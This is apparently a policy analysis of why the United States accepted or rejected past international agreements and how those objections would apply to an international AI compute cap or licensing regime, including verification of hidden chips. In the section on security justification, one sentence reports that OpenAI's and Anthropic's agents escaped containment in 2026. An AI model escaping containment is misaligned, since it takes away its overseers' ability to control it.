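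In December 2020, before the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment, Congress passed a law that cuts American HFC production and consumption on the amendment's schedule by giving companies a shrinking supply of allowances. One of its two main sponsors was John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell makes a replacement refrigerant. Trump signed it as part of a large spending bill. By the time of the Senate vote, American companies already had to make the cuts, so staying out of the amendment would have gained them little and put their export markets at risk.

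The Senate approved the amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. Opponents complained that China got more time to comply. In response, senators voted 96 to 0 for a separate declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country under the treaty, but the declaration did not change China's deadlines.

American support for the details has since weakened. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed delaying some of the domestic deadlines for switching equipment to new refrigerants, though the proposal left the legal cap on the gases in place.

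### Which differences mattered?

| Rule | Did it restrict China? | Main US industry position | Consequence of staying out | Where would the money go? | US result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping framework | Yes | Chamber of Commerce opposed | Other countries' ports could apply it | Ships would pay an IMO fund | Blocked so far |
| Global minimum tax | China agreed to the plan but had not enacted it by January 2026 | Mostly opposed | Other countries could tax US profits | National treasuries | Exempt from two of three steps |
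| Kyoto Protocol | No targets | Mostly opposed | No trade penalty | A share of some carbon credits would help poor countries adapt | Signed, never ratified |
| Kigali Amendment | Yes, with later deadlines | In favor | Ban on HFC trade from 2033 | Governments pay a fund for poorer countries | Ratified |

Support from domestic producers best fits these results. The Senate approved the one rule that American manufacturers wanted, and the US government fought the three that important American industries opposed. The natural gas dispute also fits, since DiBella's demand would let American companies make sales from part of the shipping rule.

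Binding China to an agreement helps win American support, but it does not seem to be enough. The main stated objection to Kyoto was that it did not bind China, and Manchin similarly worried that other countries would not adopt the minimum tax. The shipping framework would apply to Chinese ships on the same terms as everyone else's, yet American officials still said it would favor China. They considered who would gain from the rule as well as who had to obey it. The Senate did not insist on identical treatment in 2022, when it accepted later deadlines for China after American companies had endorsed the deal.

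The Kigali Amendment and the global minimum tax both carried penalties for staying out, but the penalties had opposite effects in the United States. American manufacturers already wanted to join Kigali, and the threat of losing HFC exports gave them another reason to urge Washington to ratify it. Companies facing the minimum tax wanted protection from it, and the threat of foreign top-up taxes led Congress to write a retaliatory tax. A penalty may therefore add to existing support in the United States, but it is unlikely to create much new support.

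The Montreal Protocol has had an international fund since the early 1990s, and the United States has been its largest contributor, so a fund alone does not explain American opposition to the IMO plan. Congress votes on the American contribution to the Montreal fund each year and can reduce it. Under the IMO plan, shipping companies would pay the fund directly and Congress would have no say. Trump's promise that there would be "no global taxes" while he is president therefore applies much more to the IMO fund than to the Montreal one.

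Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds even members who voted against it, though in practice members decide by consensus. Successive administrations' acceptance of this rule also weakens the claim that Washington never lets an international body decide for it. American industry supported that treaty, while officials treated the IMO's similar voting rule as an attack on American sovereignty.

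### How far can four cases go?

The four cases differ in several ways at once, so they cannot separate these explanations. American producers supported the Kigali Amendment partly because it covered their competitors and threatened their exports if the United States stayed out. Trump was also president for the two most recent refusals, while Democrats controlled the Senate that approved Kigali. Kyoto shows that Democrats can also reject a limit, but it doesn't show how a different president would have handled the shipping charge.

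The answer also depends on which cases are chosen. In April 1997, three months before the vote on Kyoto, the same Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. That treaty allows international inspectors into American chemical plants. The chemical industry supported it, and staying out would have restricted some of the industry's exports, as it would have with Kigali. But in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat without detection and that the United States might need to test again. Neither argument had much to do with what producers wanted. The United States may therefore judge security treaties on different grounds from environmental and tax agreements.

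Another reason for caution is that a limit on computing power might leave an AI developer with nothing equivalent to sell, whereas a company that sells less HFC-134a can sell another refrigerant, and its customers can keep their buildings cool. Governments can sometimes agree on a limit before substitutes are ready. DuPont, then the largest producer of ozone-damaging chemicals, had largely stopped looking for replacements in the early 1980s and resumed when it began to expect regulation. But it had good reason to think chemists could find replacements.

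## Which objections would carry over to a compute cap or a licensing system?

Researchers have written several detailed plans for limiting AI by international agreement, though no government has adopted one. The plans differ most in how much computing power they allow and in who would check compliance. Both choices affect which American objections would apply.

### What the proposals would do

One of the strictest plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

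Leading developers passed that limit years ago. Even DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model known for its low cost, used about four times that much compute. The ban would therefore stop developers from building more capable general models, possibly for decades, though people could keep using existing ones.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, together they would perform 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. Inspectors would at first have physical access to monitored chips. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could admit other powerful states. Members would use export controls and sanctions to stop outsiders from building superintelligence, and could go further if those failed.

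Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because a fixed limit on computing power would otherwise permit steadily more capable models. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. They concede that their proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

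Other plans would allow up to a thousand times as much computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and lists any limits they set. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring from 10^25. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) would also limit running AI systems to 10^20 operations a second, a speed that about 100,000 H100 chips could reach.

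The proposed limits have changed as models have grown. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) recommended a ban above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in Miotti's later plan.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed common standards and licensing instead of a cap. Their system would work as follows:

1. Governments set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum safety standards.
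2. Each country's own regulator applies the standards to the developers there.
3. The organization certifies countries, not companies, that meet the standards.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified ones, and can refuse to sell them AI chips.

The organization could also require countries to enforce these trade bans to keep their own certification. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing access to other markets. The plan covers only civilian AI, so military and intelligence projects would be exempt.

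An international body could instead license AI models itself. The international authority that OpenAI suggested in 2023 comes closest to this.

### Where an equal cap would fall

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. American developers have probably used more since Grok 4's release in July 2025, but they rarely publish the figures. Training compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which would imply runs of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

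The largest known Chinese training runs are much smaller. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the top Chinese entry is Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25. Epoch inferred that number from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25, is more precise. Epoch's later table, which extends to December 2025, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, an estimate Epoch labels speculative.

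China's 2026 models do not seem to have changed this much. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one), times the number of tokens in training. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* gives 49 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, or about 10^25 FLOP. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 104 billion parameters for each token for Moonshot's larger Kimi K3. With the same number of tokens, K3 would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many, to reach 10^26.

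If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP, the testing threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, the cap would fall between the largest known US run and the largest known Chinese run.

| Cap (FLOP) | Largest known American run (5 × 10^26) | Largest known Chinese run (3.6 × 10^25) | Whom the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Half the cap | 4% of the cap | Neither, though unpublished American runs may exceed it |
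| 10^26 | 5 times the cap | 36% of the cap | Only American developers |
| 10^25 | 50 times the cap | 3.6 times the cap | Both |
| 10^24 | 500 times the cap | 36 times the cap | Both |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would require xAI to cut its largest training run by 80%, while Zhipu could almost triple its own. Only American developers would have to change anything, even though the same limit would apply to all developers.

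That would not last. Epoch AI found in January 2025 that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had been growing 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, Chinese developers would reach the 10^26 cap in about a year and a 10^27 cap in a little over three. But by then, the American lead in the size of training runs would be gone.

The loss would matter because computing power is the main American advantage. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much of it as Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that Chinese labs probably can't make up a tenfold gap through efficiency. They can copy American methods, but American labs can copy theirs too. Training on the output of American models may cut the computing power they need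 severalfold, but probably not tenfold. An equal cap would close the gap for them in the largest training runs.

American labs would keep some of their advantage under a cap on training alone, because they would still have more chips for serving customers and for experiments, which use most of AI labs' computing power. Chinese negotiators might therefore ask for a cap on data centers as well. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A cap at half the Tennessee site's capacity would force its owner to shrink it but let Huawei expand Horinger sevenfold.

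Negotiators could instead require equal percentage cuts. If each side cut its largest run by 80%, the largest American run would be 10^26 FLOP and the largest Chinese run about 7 × 10^24. That would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to agree. Still, countries have accepted unequal limits before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan renounced the treaty in 1934.

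### A license with a three-month wait

Licensing would have different effects. Suppose, for illustration, that developers must get a license before releasing any model above a threshold, and that the review takes three months and costs $10 million. Suppose also that an American developer spends $500 million on a training run and a Chinese developer spends $50 million.

The flat fee would be a larger burden for the smaller company, adding 20% to the Chinese developer's cost and 2% to the American developer's. But the delay would probably cost more than the fee. If the American model would bring in an extra $200 million a month, a three-month delay would cost its developer $600 million, or 60 times the fee.

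The effect on the rivalry with China would depend on the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the gap at four to five months for Kimi K3. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only American developers would have to wait, and a five-month lead would shrink to two months. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, developers of the largest Chinese models would have to wait too, and the lead would stay at about five months.

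This calculation probably overstates the American loss from the higher threshold, because Chinese labs that train on the output of American models would have to wait for those models too. But a model near the lower threshold, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, might avoid review altogether.

A three-month review would also slow AI much less than a cap. Developers could start training the next model while they waited, so each model would be released three months later, but the time between releases would not have to grow. A review before training would cost developers more if it left chips idle, though they could apply early to avoid this.

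Backlogs could lengthen the wait. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One international office would have to review them all, while national regulators could divide the work.

### Six objections, four designs

The ratings below show how strongly each objection would probably apply to each design. They are inferences from the complaints American officials have made and from how the proposals would work.

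| Objection | Worldwide cap | US–China cap | Licenses from an international body | National licenses to a common standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Strong at 10^26, weaker at 10^25 | Strong at 10^26, weaker at 10^25 | Medium | Weak |
| Revenue | Weak | Weak | Medium | Weak |
| Jurisdiction | Strong | Medium | Very strong | Medium |
| Speech | Weak, unless it restricts research | Weak, unless it restricts research | Medium | Weak |
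| Innovation | Very strong | Very strong | Strong | Medium |
| Rivalry | Medium | Medium | Medium | Strong |

The discrimination objection depends on where the cap is set. Of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 26 came from American developers, four from Chinese, two from French and one from a Saudi developer. The only two with estimates above 10^26 were American. Critics could therefore call a cap of 10^26 discriminatory, much as they do the thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act. But the United States would have agreed to the cap. That would weaken the complaint legally, though perhaps not politically, since a later president could blame the one who signed.

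Under licensing, discrimination could also come from individual decisions. An international body might review a Chinese application faster than an American one, or ask for less evidence. If each country issued its own licenses, American officials would decide on American models, and American firms would have little to complain about except that other countries were more lenient.

A cap raises no money, and fees for national licenses would go to the US Treasury. The revenue objection applies more to an international body, because someone must pay for it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization they propose could monitor companies for countries that lack the staff to do so, and that it or another body should spread the benefits of AI widely. If fees from American developers paid for that work, the US government could object as it does to the proposed shipping fund. Contributions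 approved by Congress would be easier to defend.

The jurisdiction objection would be strongest against licenses from an international body. Foreign officials could stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States, which no EU law allows. A cap leaves officials less discretion because the treaty sets the limit, but someone would have to lower it as training methods improved. A vote of all members could impose a new limit on an unwilling United States, though Washington could presumably block the change on MIRI's two-country council.

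National licenses would avoid most of these objections, since American companies would deal with an American regulator. The international organization would still judge whether that regulator was strict enough, and other countries would ban American AI products if it decided the regulator was too lenient. Critics would then object that foreigners were supervising the American government, which might offend Congress more than a fine on Google does.

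A limit on training compute applies regardless of what a model says, so the speech objection mostly disappears. Licensing could revive it if the standards covered disinformation or political content. China already requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so Americans would have good reason to distrust any content standard that Beijing had helped to write. Limiting the standards to security risks could avoid the problem.

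The research restrictions MIRI proposes raise a different free speech problem, because the US Constitution protects scientific publication. Scher and colleagues reply that the government already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But far more people work on AI outside government, and restrictions on what they may study or publish would probably face lawsuits.

### No market to leave

The innovation objection applies to all four designs, and most strongly to a cap. The EU's AI Act raises the cost of selling a large model in Europe, whereas a cap would stop developers from training the model anywhere.

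How much a cap would hold back AI depends on whether research continues. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a cap of 10^26 would be a fivefold cut. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could reach the same capability under the cap in about a year and a half. A cap of 10^24 would be a 500-fold cut and take nearly six years to make up. Both times are probably underestimates, because a cap would also limit the large experiments that help researchers find better methods.

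Supporters of a cap could use the shorter figure to reassure critics that progress would continue. But if a model too dangerous to build today would fit under the same limit 18 months later, the cap would offer little safety. Supporters would have to keep lowering it or restrict research, and either would strengthen the innovation objection. A cap mild enough to satisfy most critics might achieve little.

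American companies can also avoid EU law by delaying a launch, as Meta did with its AI assistant, though they go without EU users in the meantime. Under a worldwide cap, a company would have no other market where it could release a larger model, and under a US–China cap it would have to move its training to a third country. So companies that put up with EU rules, or delay a launch, might fight a treaty much harder.

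A rule that developers could not escape would also have advantages for them. No rival could gain by ignoring it, and developers would save the cost of ever larger training runs. The leading companies would benefit most, because newcomers could not overtake them by spending more. Vice President Vance has complained that regulation in general favors incumbents.

Countries could withdraw from an agreement even though companies could not leave. Most arms treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice. American developers who disliked a cap would have to persuade the president to withdraw. Other countries would worry about how quickly those developers could train a large model afterwards. With 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, a developer could finish a training run of 10^26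 FLOP in under 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they would let countries keep their chips, partly because destroying the chips would be even harder to agree on.

Washington could refuse to join. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, every certified country would then ban imports of American companies' AI, and Washington might retaliate as it did over the shipping charge.

### Could each side check the other?

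Unlike EU law, a reciprocal cap can answer the rivalry objection. The EU can regulate what Chinese companies sell in Europe but has no control over what they train in China. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could limit training runs in both countries. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute behind leading models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, so a deal between them would cover most training of such models.

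A US–China cap would not cover all frontier AI development for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers elsewhere would probably reach the American and Chinese level within a couple of years if nobody stopped them. The cap would therefore need export controls on chips or, eventually, more members. A worldwide cap would avoid this problem from the start, but more governments would have to agree to it and accept inspections.

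The greater difficulty is proving that China obeys. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible. Inspectors could watch known data centers and, if in doubt, shut them down. A few companies control chip production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands makes the only machines that can print the finest chips, and three companies make the specialized memory.

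The proposed solution for new chips would still be demanding for China, because it would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Huawei makes its own AI chips because American export controls limit what China can buy. Beijing would have to open its chip industry to foreign inspection or shut part of it down.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the total. Governments with inspectors and spies would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

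A hidden site of that size could quickly exceed a low cap. If each of its 10,000 chips sustained 10^15 operations a second, the site would take about six days to reach five times a cap of 10^24 FLOP, two months for a cap of 10^25, and 19 months for a cap of 10^26. To equip it, China would need to hide less than 1% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch attributes to it without naming an owner.

The easiest cap to verify is a higher one that binds only the United States. A cap of 10^25 or lower would restrain both the United States and China from the start, but China could break it with a much smaller secret site. American critics could object that the higher cap is unequal and the lower one is unenforceable, and they would be partly right about both.

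This argument against a cap is not decisive. A secret project would also have to hide thousands of chips, their power supply and a team of skilled researchers for years, and a single defector could expose it. The United States would also face a risk without an agreement, since China can now train models of any size its chips allow. Whether verification is good enough depends on how much a small violation would matter. An imperfect inspection system might be adequate if one run at five times the limit would bring China only a few months of progress, but almost no system would be adequate if that run could produce a decisive weapon.

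Inspection would also have to be mutual, so Chinese inspectors, or international ones that Beijing trusted, would need access to American data centers. That would revive the trade secrets complaint that companies made about the EU's code of practice. The complaint would be stronger here, because the inspectors might report to a competitor's government. Trager and colleagues would leave inspection of companies to national regulators, partly to avoid such leaks, but American officials would then have to rely largely on a Chinese regulator's word about Chinese labs. Of the four designs, national licenses best answer the objection about jurisdiction but do the least to answer the one about rivalry.

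### Would a security justification change the argument?

Supporters of a cap could present it as a matter of national security instead of regulation. In Aguirre's example of how a cap might begin, the US executive branch asks companies, "for reasons of national security", to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. An agreement with other countries could follow.

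Presenting a cap as a security measure has some chance of working in Washington. The Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models on security grounds while attacking regulation in general, and both parties have accepted costly controls on chip exports. A president who called a cap a defense against dangerous AI could still claim that regulation harms innovation. American companies would also find it harder to object publicly to a security measure than to a rule from Brussels.

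But a general fear of AI may not justify a particular compute limit. Officials acted against Anthropic because of what its models could do, not because of the computing power used to train them. The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 pointed to poor containment, which better testing might fix. In the literature covered by *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), training compute serves as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous, and some researchers want to combine it with other measures. These points support a license based on tests more directly than they support a flat ban above a compute threshold.

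Many others besides Nvidia could still raise the innovation objection, including investors who paid for data centers expecting growth and companies in fields such as drug development, which could say that a cap would deny them better tools. Officials who share Kratsios's view that the greatest dangers are speculative would reject the security argument. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position to object in principle, because their leaders have called for international coordination or slower development, but they could still dispute the level of the cap and the inspections.

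Opponents could also make their own security argument, that if AI is powerful enough to threaten the country, the United States should have the most powerful AI. Defense officials as well as companies would then raise the rivalry objection, making it harder to dismiss as commercial lobbying.

The armed forces would probably ask for an exemption. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect arms control to be slower and more difficult. A licensing system for commercial products could work without covering military AI, but a cap could not, because either government could move its largest training runs into a military laboratory. MIRI's draft is meant to catch secret state projects, so the Pentagon would have to let others verify how it uses its chips. The security argument might win over officials who oppose regulation but lose the military's support.
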